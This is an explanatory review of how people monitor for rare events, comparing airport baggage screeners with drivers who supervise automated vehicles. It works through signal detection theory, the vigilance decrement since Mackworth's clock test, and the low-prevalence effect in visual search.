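# Monitoring for rare events: airport screeners, drivers of automated vehicles and the limits of the comparison

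## The screener, the supervising driver and how their errors are measured

Monitoring for rare events means inspecting many ordinary items, or watching an ordinary scene for hours, to catch the occasional thing that matters. Airport baggage screening is the best-known example. Radiologists who read screening mammograms and inspectors on production lines do the same kind of work. More recently, so do drivers who supervise cars that steer themselves, since they must watch for failures that seldom happen.

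Psychologists have documented two ways people fall short at such work. Detection drops over the course of a long watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. People also miss a larger share of targets when they are rare than when the same targets appear often, which is called the low-prevalence effect. The two are easy to confuse because jobs with rare targets usually also involve long watches.

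Airport screening motivated much of the research on rare targets. How far the findings apply to drivers of automated vehicles depends on what screeners and drivers each do, and on whether their errors can be counted in the same way.

### At the checkpoint

A passenger's belongings pass through an X-ray machine on a tray, and the screener searches the image for guns, knives, explosives and other prohibited items. Software colours organic matter orange, metal blue and anything in between green, and denser objects look darker. The colours are of limited help because food and clothing appear orange, as most explosives do, and many harmless objects are metal. Objects in the image are also partly transparent and overlap, so the screener has to work out which outline belongs to which object. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners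 Search for Threats*, point out that a radiologist knows roughly where everything in a body should be, whereas a packed bag has no standard layout.

The screener then clears or rejects the tray. Practice varies between airports and countries, but the search often takes only about six seconds, with a queue of passengers waiting. Newer machines add a second view at right angles to the first, or a three-dimensional scan that the screener can view slice by slice. Donnelly and colleagues think these machines change how difficult the task is without fundamentally changing its nature.

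Screeners reject a tray when they see a weapon in it, but also when it is too cluttered for them to be sure that nothing is hidden there. A "yes" from a screener therefore often means only that they could not rule out a weapon. In either case, a colleague usually opens the bag within minutes and searches it by hand.

### In the driver's seat

SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Two of them matter most here. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, typically by holding its lane and keeping its distance from the car ahead. The person in the driver's seat is still the driver. A chart of the levels by SAE (2021) puts the duty bluntly: the driver must supervise constantly, and must steer, brake or accelerate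 whenever safety requires it. At Level 4, or high automation, the system does all of the driving within set limits, such as one district of a city, and if something fails it brings the car to a safe stop by itself. Anyone on board is a passenger. (Level 3 lies between them: the driver may stop supervising but has to take over when the car asks.)

As Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a Level 2 car is not required to warn the driver of a problem. The driver is supposed to notice it unaided and step in before a crash. The problem is sometimes a hazard on the road and sometimes the car's own mistake, as when a car that has stopped at every stop sign for months does not slow for the next one. An error that comes without any alert is called a silent failure, and the driver can detect it only by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing.

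A safety driver is a trained employee who sits in an automated vehicle under test, watches it drive and intervenes when needed. To an onlooker, this looks the same as supervising a Level 2 car. Under an earlier edition of the SAE standard (SAE, 2018), however, a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 when a test driver supervises it, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. Koopman, who worries that companies can exploit this rule to escape regulation, replies that the difference is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer".

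What supervising drivers miss depends more on their preparation than on their label. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends that test drivers receive thorough training on the automated system, the conditions it can handle and how to control the vehicle (AVSC, 2019). SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) recommends pairing novice testers with experienced ones, and it expressly excludes Levels 1 and 2. The buyer of a Level 2 car may have learned its limits from the owner's manual, if at all. Applying results from one group to the other therefore requires some care.

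The safety driver's job is also meant to end, whereas a Level 2 driver's has no planned end date. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Nuro had kept a safety operator in the driver's seat of its Lucid test cars since December 2025, and that the cars began running without one on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026.

The levels describe what the human is supposed to do and are not evidence of what people do in practice. ISO and SAE International (2021), in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, state that a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". Testing whether people can fill the role requires experiments and a way of scoring errors.

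### Hits, misses and false alarms

Prevalence is the share of inspected items, or of moments watched, that contain a real target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts it well below 1% for airport baggage, compared with the usual baseline of 50% in laboratory search tasks.

When a target is present, the observer either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). When no target is present, a report is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of targets that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items reported. The two rates have different denominators, which produces some odd results when targets are rare.

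In an invented example, one million bags pass through a checkpoint and ten of them contain a threat. The screeners catch 90% of threats and wrongly reject 2% of harmless bags. They therefore find nine of the ten threats and reject about 20,000 of the 999,990 harmless bags. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of alarms that are real, is only 9 in roughly 20,009, or about one in 2,200.

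Catching the tenth threat would hardly change that figure. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would help much more, but it would still leave about 1,000 false alarms alongside nine correct alarms. The percentage of correct decisions is not a useful measure either, because a screener who let every bag through would be right 99.999% of the time, compared with about 98% for the screeners in the example.

The same arithmetic applies to automatic alarms, whether at a checkpoint or in a car. If the event is rare enough, nearly all of even an accurate detector's alarms will be false, and the person who has to respond learns this from experience.

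### Separating ability from readiness to report

Suppose one screener catches 93% of threats and another catches 69%. The first may be better at reading X-ray images, or may just reject more bags. Hit rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The standard tool for doing so is signal detection theory, which grew in the 1950s out of engineers' work on detecting signals in noisy communication channels.

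Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of a walk on a foggy night. The walker hears something like footsteps and perhaps sees a shape ahead. The theory treats these cues as a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. This number varies between occasions even when the facts are the same, so its values form two overlapping bell curves, one centred on a lower value for when nobody is there and one centred on a higher value for when somebody is. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes some cut-off.

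Two quantities describe such an observer. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It expresses how well the observer can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. At c = 0 the observer favours neither answer. A higher value means that the observer demands more evidence before saying "target", which produces fewer false alarms and more misses. (The literature calls a high criterion "conservative" and a low one "liberal"; "strict" and "lenient" are plainer.) Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

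d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The screeners in the invented case therefore have a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of about 0.39, which means they are very good at telling threats from harmless bags and somewhat strict about reporting a threat.

The two screeners who catch 93% and 69% can have the same ability. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is 2 and the cut-off is half a standard deviation below the midpoint, which gives 93% hits and 31% false alarms. If the cut-off moves to half a standard deviation above the midpoint, the same observer scores 69% hits and 7% false alarms, so misses more than quadruple although d′ is unchanged.

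The distinction affects which remedies work. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion. They add that remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

These measures have weaknesses, some of which are most serious when targets are rare. The formula for d′ assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. If they are not, a change of criterion will show up as a change in d′. Researchers cannot test this assumption with "yes" and "no" answers alone, so they have to ask for confidence ratings. At 2% prevalence, a session of 1,000 bags has only 20 targets, so one extra miss lowers the hit rate by five percentage points. An observer who raises no false alarms has a z(F) of minus infinity, so researchers add half a hit and half a false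 alarm to the counts, and one trial to each total, before calculating the rates.

The theory also assumes that the observer was looking. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University in Canada, describes a 1963 argument that people on a long watch may at times stop attending to the display, and so make no reports, true or false. In the data, these lapses would be hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, although they are neither. The possibility seems to matter more for a driver, who can look out of the side window for ten seconds, than for a screener who has to press a button for every tray.

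False-alarm rates are also harder to define for drivers than for screeners. A screener makes one decision per tray, so the number of chances for a false alarm is known. A driver who sees no problem does nothing, and it is unclear how many correct rejections that amounts to. If a driver brakes needlessly once an hour, the false-alarm rate is 1 in 3,600 when counted by the second, but 1 in 360 when counted in ten-second stretches. With the same hit rate, this choice of unit shifts d′ by about 0.7. A d′ from a study of continuous driving is comparable with one from a baggage study only if the researchers divide the drive into separate events, for instance by showing short video clips.

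### Why a sensible observer misses rare targets

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* uses the example of looking for lions. In a local park, most people would glance around briefly and would not cry out at a patch of light brown fur. On the Serengeti, the same people might search all day and shout at the same patch. Both habits are reasonable. In the park, the walker has a lower quitting threshold (how long a searcher looks before deciding that no target is present) and a stricter criterion, so they need more evidence before saying "lion".

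For the criterion, it is possible to work out exactly how much stricter an observer ought to be. Let x be the strength of the evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so that the curves have their centres at −d′/2 and +d′/2. Dividing the height of the target curve at x by the height of the other gives the likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable this evidence is with a target than without one. For two normal curves of equal width it simplifies to:

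likelihood ratio = exp(d′ × x)

An observer who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should say "target" when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of speaking up. By Bayes' rule, that happens when the likelihood ratio is greater than a number β:

β = (odds against a target) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The odds against a target are (1 − p)/p, where p is the prevalence. Setting exp(d′ × x) equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best cut-off:

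c = ln(β) / d′

Landy derives the same rule but measures the criterion from the centre of the no-target curve, which adds d′/2. Because the rule uses a logarithm, rarity and the cost of a miss have additive effects on the criterion, with rarity raising it and the cost of a miss lowering it.

The table applies the rule to an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion (c) | Targets missed | Harmless items reported |
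|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 4% | 1 | 1.27 | 51% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 24 | 0 | 11% | 11% |

In the first three rows, the observer's eyesight, skill and effort stay constant, but the miss rate climbs from 11% to 72% as prevalence falls. If misses and false alarms are equally serious, the observer is right to use a stricter criterion when targets are rare, because it minimizes total errors. Out of 1,000 bags at 4% prevalence, 40 contain a target. With the criterion at zero, the observer would miss about 4 of them and raise about 101 false alarms, for a total of 105 errors. With the stricter criterion, the observer misses about 20, half of the targets, but raises only about 6 false alarms, for a total of 26 errors.

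In the last row, a miss counts as 24 times as bad as a false alarm. This exactly cancels the odds of 24 to 1 against a target, so the best criterion returns to zero. With this weighting, the strict criterion does as much harm per 1,000 bags as about 494 false alarms, compared with about 203 for the neutral one. An observer who is neither lazy nor tired can therefore miss many rare targets by following a sensible rule that gives misses and false alarms the wrong weights.

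Airport screening is an extreme instance. A false alarm means a hand search and an irritated passenger, while a miss could mean a hijacking. Landy calls the screener's situation difficult because these consequences support a lenient criterion, while the rarity of threats supports a strict one. As a rough illustration, with ten threats in a million bags and a d′ of 2.5, the best criterion is zero only if one miss is as bad as about 100,000 false alarms. A checkpoint that weighed errors this way would have to open more than 100,000 harmless bags in every million. That could well be the right choice, but passengers and the screener's supervisor would notice how many bags were being opened.

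Higher sensitivity eases the conflict, because d′ divides the expression. At 1% prevalence and equal costs, raising d′ from 2.5 to 3.5 cuts the ideal observer's misses from 72% to 33%. This is a reason to pay for clearer images and better training, even if the screener's readiness to say "reject" never changes.

The ideal observer is less reliable as a forecast of human behaviour. People typically shift their criterion in the right direction when prevalence or payoffs change, but Landy notes that they shift it less than the ideal observer would. They also have to guess the prevalence from experience, and they may give less weight to harm to strangers than to a growing queue. The formula is best used as a benchmark. It predicts some rise in misses at low prevalence even for an attentive observer, so such a rise does not prove inattention, and experimenters can compare the rise they measure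 with the predicted one.

### Time on watch and frequency of targets

To demonstrate a vigilance decrement, an experimenter keeps the frequency of targets constant and compares the beginning of a watch with its end. To demonstrate a low-prevalence effect, the experimenter compares sessions of similar length in which targets are either common or rare. The low-prevalence effect can occur even in a short watch if the observer knows, or has had the chance to learn, that targets are rare.

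Caruso and colleagues describe the low-prevalence effect as mainly a shift to a stricter criterion (a rise in c). *The vigilance decrement* recounts a dispute of some sixty years over whether the vigilance decrement involves a fall in sensitivity (d′), a stricter criterion, or both. A stricter criterion could therefore come from either effect, and only a study's design can distinguish between them.

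*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun examined the effects of both target frequency and time on task. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six disks, and the target was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Targets made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. Where targets were more frequent, people scored more hits but also raised more false alarms, as they would with a more lenient criterion. Hits and false alarms both tended to decline during the session, and the criterion rose a little. It rose more where targets were rare, so rarity appears to have made the effect of time somewhat worse. Averaged over the different frequencies, d′ did not change with time.

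The vigilance decrement and the effect of rare targets call for different remedies. Mackworth, whose experiments opened the field in 1948, found that a half-hour rest break could reduce or remove the decrement. A break does not change how rare targets are, but adding artificial targets to the stream makes them more frequent without shortening the shift. Similarly, a driver who is ten minutes into a trip has had little time to develop a vigilance decrement. If the car has not made an error for a year and the driver reacts late to a silent failure, the more likely explanation is the rarity of such failures or the trust that the car's good record has built up.

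## Laboratory studies of long watches: detection falls with time

During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared on the radar operator's screen as small blips. The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. Noyes mentions in a short history of the field that radar operators had eight-hour shifts. In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that his practical aim was to find the best shift length.

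### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white surface on which a six-inch pointer moved in a circle. The pointer advanced one step every second but occasionally skipped a step, and the observer had to report each skip. Shalev puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than 1% of the pointer's movements were targets, so the task combined a long watch with low prevalence.

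*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council, describes observers who watched for two hours without a break. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that. Later experiments with other tasks produced a similar decline. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Its size varies a good deal. In three early experiments from different laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

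The effect also appears in recent work with modern equipment. Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, had 28 students watch four striped discs that rotated in unison, ticking twice a second, and press a key whenever one fell out of step. Performance declined over the 30 minutes, even though targets appeared as often as six times a minute.

Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. The half-hour rest break after the first half hour of work brought a complete recovery. Telling people how well they were doing also helped. Another group had to listen for a telephone message during a two-hour watch. Waiting for the message made their detection worse overall, but detection improved sharply when it came, after an hour. A further group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone. Mackworth warned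 them to be on high alert and expect more signals when it did, but the warning had no effect.

Observers did better after a telephone message urging them to try harder, but the call also interrupted their watch, so it is hard to tell whether the exhortation helped. *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement to the interruption and states that urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. The danger-zone group's results support this reading, since the group had a reason to concentrate but no break in the monotony. A 1958 experiment by Jenkins also supports it, as a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A call with a neutral message would have helped separate the effect of the interruption from that of the exhortation.

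### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

Mackworth counted only the signals that were detected, so his results could not show whether people had become worse at seeing skips or more reluctant to report them. In 1963 two research teams used signal detection theory to find out and reached opposite conclusions.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory, in Cambridge, found that the criterion became stricter. However, the share of targets detected did not fall in their 1963 study, so there was no decline to explain. Their 1965 follow-up was more convincing. Observers saw a flash every 3.5 seconds, looked for slightly brighter ones, and said each time whether they were sure of their answer. Broadbent and Gregory found no sign of a fall in d′.

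Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had observers watch a clock hand that moved smoothly and sometimes paused for an instant. d′ fell over the watch. It also fell in a forced-choice version of the task, in which observers had to choose between alternatives, so reluctance to report a signal cannot explain that decline.

Differences in the speed of the tasks explained some of the disagreement. In 1965 Jane Mackworth showed that when observers watched for brighter flashes in a series, d′ fell if the flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. Raja Parasuraman later proposed that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly, roughly one every 2.5 seconds or faster, and the observer also had to compare each event with a standard held in memory.

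Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds. Some participants listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others heard a series of tones and listened for one slightly louder than the rest, so they had to remember how loud the ordinary tone was. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, with the same proportion of targets at both speeds. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in every group, as they would with a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the ordinary tone and heard 30 sounds a minute.

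In 1995 Judi See and colleagues published a meta-analysis that contradicted this rule, finding that sensitivity also fell in many tasks that did not meet Parasuraman's two conditions. The analysis covered 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. It measured the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of each watch, relative to the variability of the scores. The average drop was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the great majority of experimental conditions showed some loss. The loss was large when Parasuraman's two conditions were met and the judgement was sensory, such as one of brightness or loudness, with the predicted loss rising to about 1.0 at the fastest event rates. See and colleagues concluded that loss of sensitivity was much more common than researchers had thought.

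### The problem of too few false alarms

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity was an artefact. If observers hardly ever raise false alarms, a stricter criterion can lower only their hits, and the calculated d′ then falls even if their sensitivity has not changed.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 4 throughout a watch, and their criterion rises from 1 in the first half to 1.5 in the second. Their hit rate falls from 84% to 69%, and their false-alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%. With only 200 harmless events in each half, the researcher will probably count no false alarms in either. The usual correction replaces each zero with half a false alarm, which gives an estimated rate of 0.25% in both halves. The estimated d′ then falls from 3.8 to 3.3, although the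 observer's ability has not changed, and the estimated criterion rises by only half the true amount.

Thomson and colleagues tested the argument with words. Participants had to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the remaining words named ordinary objects. For the other, some of the remaining words named animals that do not have four legs. These lures appeared as often as the targets and led to more false alarms. When the researchers analysed all the words together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures only, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer fell.

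Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that an absence of false alarms distorts estimates of both the criterion and sensitivity, so it is no reason to accept one explanation and reject the other. The invented case supports this point. They also considered the word task unsuitable. Their appeal to the 1995 meta-analysis is weaker, because pooling studies does not remove a bias they share.

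Later evidence has mostly favoured Thomson's side on how common the artefact is. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), co-written by Hancock and Szalma, two of the critics, repeated the word task with 130 people in a laboratory and obtained the same result with corrected and nonparametric measures. In a large study with a different task, Luna and colleagues (2021) found that only participants whose false-alarm rate started near zero appeared to lose sensitivity. McCarley and colleagues then showed by simulation that A′, a popular alternative to d′, falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if sensitivity stays the same. The half-count correction performed much better in their simulations, although no correction can recover a change in false alarms when there are none to count.

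The objection does not apply to all of the older evidence. Jane Mackworth and Taylor's observers made many false alarms in most conditions, and the forced-choice result does not depend on a criterion. Sensitivity can therefore fall during a watch, at least when the task is to notice a momentary pause in a moving clock hand.

### Lapses of attention

Neither side had made much allowance for lapses, which hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot separate from changes in sensitivity and criterion. McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the three by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people said "yes" at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top end, because a person who is not attending will miss even an obvious target.

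McCarley and Yamani compared curves from early and late in a watch and found all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to Luna's data and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was an increase in lapses. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, review the studies that use such curves and conclude that a stricter criterion accounts for most of the fall in detection. Changes in lapses and guessing are also common, while losses of sensitivity are possible but less common.

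Detection does not always decline much with time. In their own experiment, participants saw four three-digit numbers for 1.5 seconds and judged whether the numbers came from a high or a low range. Between the first and last four minutes, lapses became more frequent and people guessed "yes" less often. But their estimates of the average also became more precise, which partly made up for the lapses, and detection changed little overall.

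Researchers still disagree, but the most recent result supports the same view. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that the criterion rose with time and d′ did not change. *Beyond detection rate*, also from the University of California, Santa Barbara, points out that commonly used tasks produce too few false alarms to estimate either measure reliably.

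For anyone responsible for a real watch, whether misses come from lapses of attention or from a strict criterion probably matters more than the older argument over d′. An observer with a strict criterion mostly misses doubtful signals and will still report an obvious one, whereas an observer whose attention has lapsed can miss either kind.

### Why detection falls

In 1955 James Deese suggested that observers keep a running average of how often signals have appeared and use it to judge when to expect another. Craig developed the idea in 1978. On this account, people try to make about as many reports as they believe there are signals. Newcomers to an experiment overestimate the number of signals, so they report too often at first and cut back as they learn. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this account.

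The theory predicts that the criterion will become stricter, which is the most dependable finding in the field. It also fits the finding that people who train with frequent signals later detect more than people who train with rare ones, however common signals are in the later test. If the theory is right, part of the laboratory decrement is the low-prevalence effect, which sets in as people learn how rare the targets are. Experienced workers already know this, so they should show less of a decrement. According to Fraulini and colleagues, Craig himself regarded the matching of reports to expected signals as a by-product of poor training.

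Expectation does not explain lapses or the fall in forced-choice performance. It also does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's rest break, because half an hour away from the clock gives the observer no new information about how often the pointer skips.

**Depleted resources.** Another theory holds that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. As evidence, Grier et al. (2003) cite the high scores that people give such tasks on a standard workload questionnaire. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that these scores are generally higher than those for mental arithmetic or searching one's memory, with mental demand and frustration contributing most. Physiological measurements partly support the theory. Fraulini and colleagues cite studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed during a watch, and slowed more when people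 had to compare signals from memory.

The depletion theory correctly predicts that rest will help and that fast, memory-heavy tasks will suffer most. It explains the effect of the telephone message less well, since an hour of watching should have depleted those observers and a short call would hardly have restored them. It also does not explain why the criterion becomes stricter in undemanding tasks as well as demanding ones. In experiments by Adams and colleagues in the 1960s, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in detection, although they missed many signals throughout.

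Other researchers attribute the decline to underload. They think the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. This account predicts that lapses increase over time, and it explains why a telephone call can help when a warning does not. It also implies that detection should decline less when the task is more interesting. In a 1984 experiment with pairs of digits, detection fell over time when the rule for a target was simple but rose when the rule was complicated. Others failed to reproduce the rise.

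The main difficulty for this theory is that faster events and a heavier memory load make the decline worse, although they leave less room for daydreaming. The workload scores that its critics also cite are ambiguous, because frustration is a large part of the score and forcing oneself to attend to something boring may well be frustrating and tiring. In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in which total capacity stays the same but people gradually lose control over how it is used, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts.

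In 1963, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett argued that people on a long watch stop attending to the display because they have to keep deciding to look at it. Their theory predicts that people will do better if they cannot look away, and Hatfield and Loeb confirmed this in 1968. When they coupled the display closely to the observer, visual performance rose to the level usual for sounds, which people can hear wherever they look. Irregular timing of events makes performance worse, presumably because observers can no longer take short rests between them.

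Looking away cannot fully explain the decline, however, because performance also falls in tasks that rely on hearing or touch. Extending the theory to cover inward inattention would make it hard to distinguish from a mind-wandering explanation.

Several of these mechanisms could operate during the same watch. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that no single theory would explain all the findings, and the Dalhousie reviewers agree.

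### Signals that stay in view

Most of the experiments described so far used signals that vanished almost at once. In *Decision and Stress* (1971), Broadbent concluded that brief signals were essential to the decline in detections. With such signals, the observer's criterion becomes stricter over time, and d′ also falls if events are fast. Detections do not decline when the signal remains until the observer responds.

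Lapses in attention would make short signals easier to miss than long ones. Suppose an observer spends 10% of a watch in lapses of five seconds each. A one-second signal goes unseen only if it begins and ends within a single lapse, which will happen to about 8% of such signals. The observer will miss about 2% of four-second signals and none that last more than five seconds, because the lapse will end before the signal does. Experiments have similarly found that detection improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds.

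Broadbent's conclusion is more than fifty years old and applies to whether people detect a signal, not how quickly. Reaction times often lengthen during a watch, and an observer who returns from a lapse will respond late even if they miss nothing. A delay of a few seconds may matter very little when a screener's X-ray image stays on the screen, but when a driver is approaching a stopped lorry, detecting it late can have the same result as missing it.

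People can still miss a signal that stays in view, because they can look straight at a target in a cluttered image, fail to recognise it and move on. Broadbent's finding therefore gives some reason to doubt that screeners' detection will fall steeply over a shift, but it does not suggest that they will find every threat.

### Is the decline a product of the laboratory?

Vigilance experiments have been criticized as artificial for almost as long as they have existed. Jerison recalled discussing the shortage of false alarms with the psychologist Donald Norman, who thought researchers should modify the task to induce more of them. Jerison objected that this might remove the elements that made it a vigilance task. In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson took a position closer to Norman's, recommending fainter signals, with a d′ between 1 and 2, and a false-alarm rate above 2%. *The vigilance decrement*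 acknowledges that such changes improve experimental control but conflict with the real situations that prompted the research. The cleanest evidence about sensitivity therefore tends to come from the tasks least like real jobs.

Faint, fleeting signals and volunteers with nothing at stake probably exaggerate the problem, but other artificial features of the experiments do not. Laboratory targets are far more common than real ones, making up 5% of the ticks in the task used by Martin and colleagues and 20% of the trials in the one used by Gyles and colleagues. Many recent experiments are also much shorter than a working shift. Shalev regards it as an open question whether a decline over a few minutes is the same phenomenon as one that develops over an hour.

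There is some evidence of this decline in more realistic settings. In a 1989 study of simulated sentry duty, US soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours, watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops and firing a rifle simulator at them. They became slower to detect the targets over time, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. The problem first arose among working radar operators, before anyone had built a laboratory task to study it. Boredom among student volunteers cannot fully explain the decline, because rats and jumping spiders show a similar one, and caffeine reduces it in both.

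Some claims about the effect go beyond this evidence. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, introduces the decrement with the example of a driver who overlooks a pedestrian on the way home, and adds that inattention causes almost a third of fatal road accidents. The accident figure is not evidence of an effect of time on task, because a driver can be inattentive in the first minute of a trip.

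Several experiments contradict Shalev's conclusion from Mackworth's results that maintaining performance over long periods is "beyond human capacity". Adams's observers performed steadily, if imperfectly, for hours. In 1981 Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until detecting certain targets had become automatic, and found no decline for those targets. If the same is true of screeners, long experience with familiar weapons could protect them from the decline that appears reliably in students new to the task.

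## Laboratory studies of visual search: rare targets are missed more often

In visual search experiments, people miss many more targets when targets are rare. This happens even though the display in most of these experiments stays on the screen until the observer answers, so Broadbent's conclusion gives little reason to expect detection to fall over time.

### The 2005 baggage experiment

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a target more often when it is rare. Volunteers looked for tools among other everyday objects in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rayed bags. They said whether each picture contained a tool, and the computer told them whether they were right. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

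The volunteers also gave up sooner when tools were rare. They answered faster and faster as they gave more correct "absent" answers. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people eventually stopped searching in less time than they needed, on average, to find a tool.

In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with guns and knives in simulated X-ray images. Observers again missed targets much more often when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, and the main change was that they adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the displays contain one.

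### Two thresholds

In the 2007 study, Wolfe's group tested the simplest explanation, that people miss rare targets only because they answer too quickly. The researchers issued "speeding tickets" for very fast answers. People took longer, but their miss rates stayed relatively high. The test was not decisive, because some people may have avoided the penalty by waiting before they began to search.

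Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested high prevalence with a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. False alarms increased, but "yes" answers were no faster than usual, and the rare "no" answers became slower. This does not fit the idea that people rush whichever answer they give most often. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell gradually over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "no" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time they took to find a target stayed about the same.

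Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects two separate thresholds. In their model, the searcher selects an item and weighs the evidence that it is a target. If the evidence exceeds a criterion, the searcher says "yes" and the search ends. Otherwise, the searcher moves on to another item, until a signal to quit that builds up during the search reaches a second threshold and the searcher says "no". When targets are rare, people need more evidence to call an item a target and stop searching sooner. A single criterion for the whole display would explain the extra misses but not the shorter searches.

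A slightly shorter search and a slightly stricter criterion for reporting a target can together cause many more misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a searcher looks at all 12 items in a display and reports the target 93% of the time when they look at it. They miss 7% of targets. If they look at only 10 items and report the target 84% of the time when they look at it, they find 10/12 × 0.84 = 70% of targets and miss 30%. The stricter criterion alone would have raised misses to 16%, and the shorter search alone to 22.5%.

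Under the model, stopping a search early should lower the measured d′, because the searcher misses more targets but makes almost as many false alarms. In the same example, if each harmless item has a 0.2% chance of causing a false alarm, the shorter search alone reduces d′ from about 3.5 to 2.8. Wolfe and Van Wert found no change in d′, which is a difficulty for the model.

The evidence may vary more when a target is present than when it is absent. If so, a stricter criterion would raise the calculated d′ and could hide the loss from stopping the search early. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*) note that studies varying the frequency of targets have cast doubt on d′ as a measure for this kind of work. An unchanged d′ is therefore weak evidence that people search as thoroughly as before.

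### What eye movements add

Searchers who miss a target press the same key whether they never looked at it or looked at it and dismissed it, but eye tracking can distinguish the two errors. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites a 2016 study by Peltier and Becker in which most errors occurred because people said "no" before inspecting the target. It also cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had not looked at the area around the tumour in more than a third of the cancers they missed.

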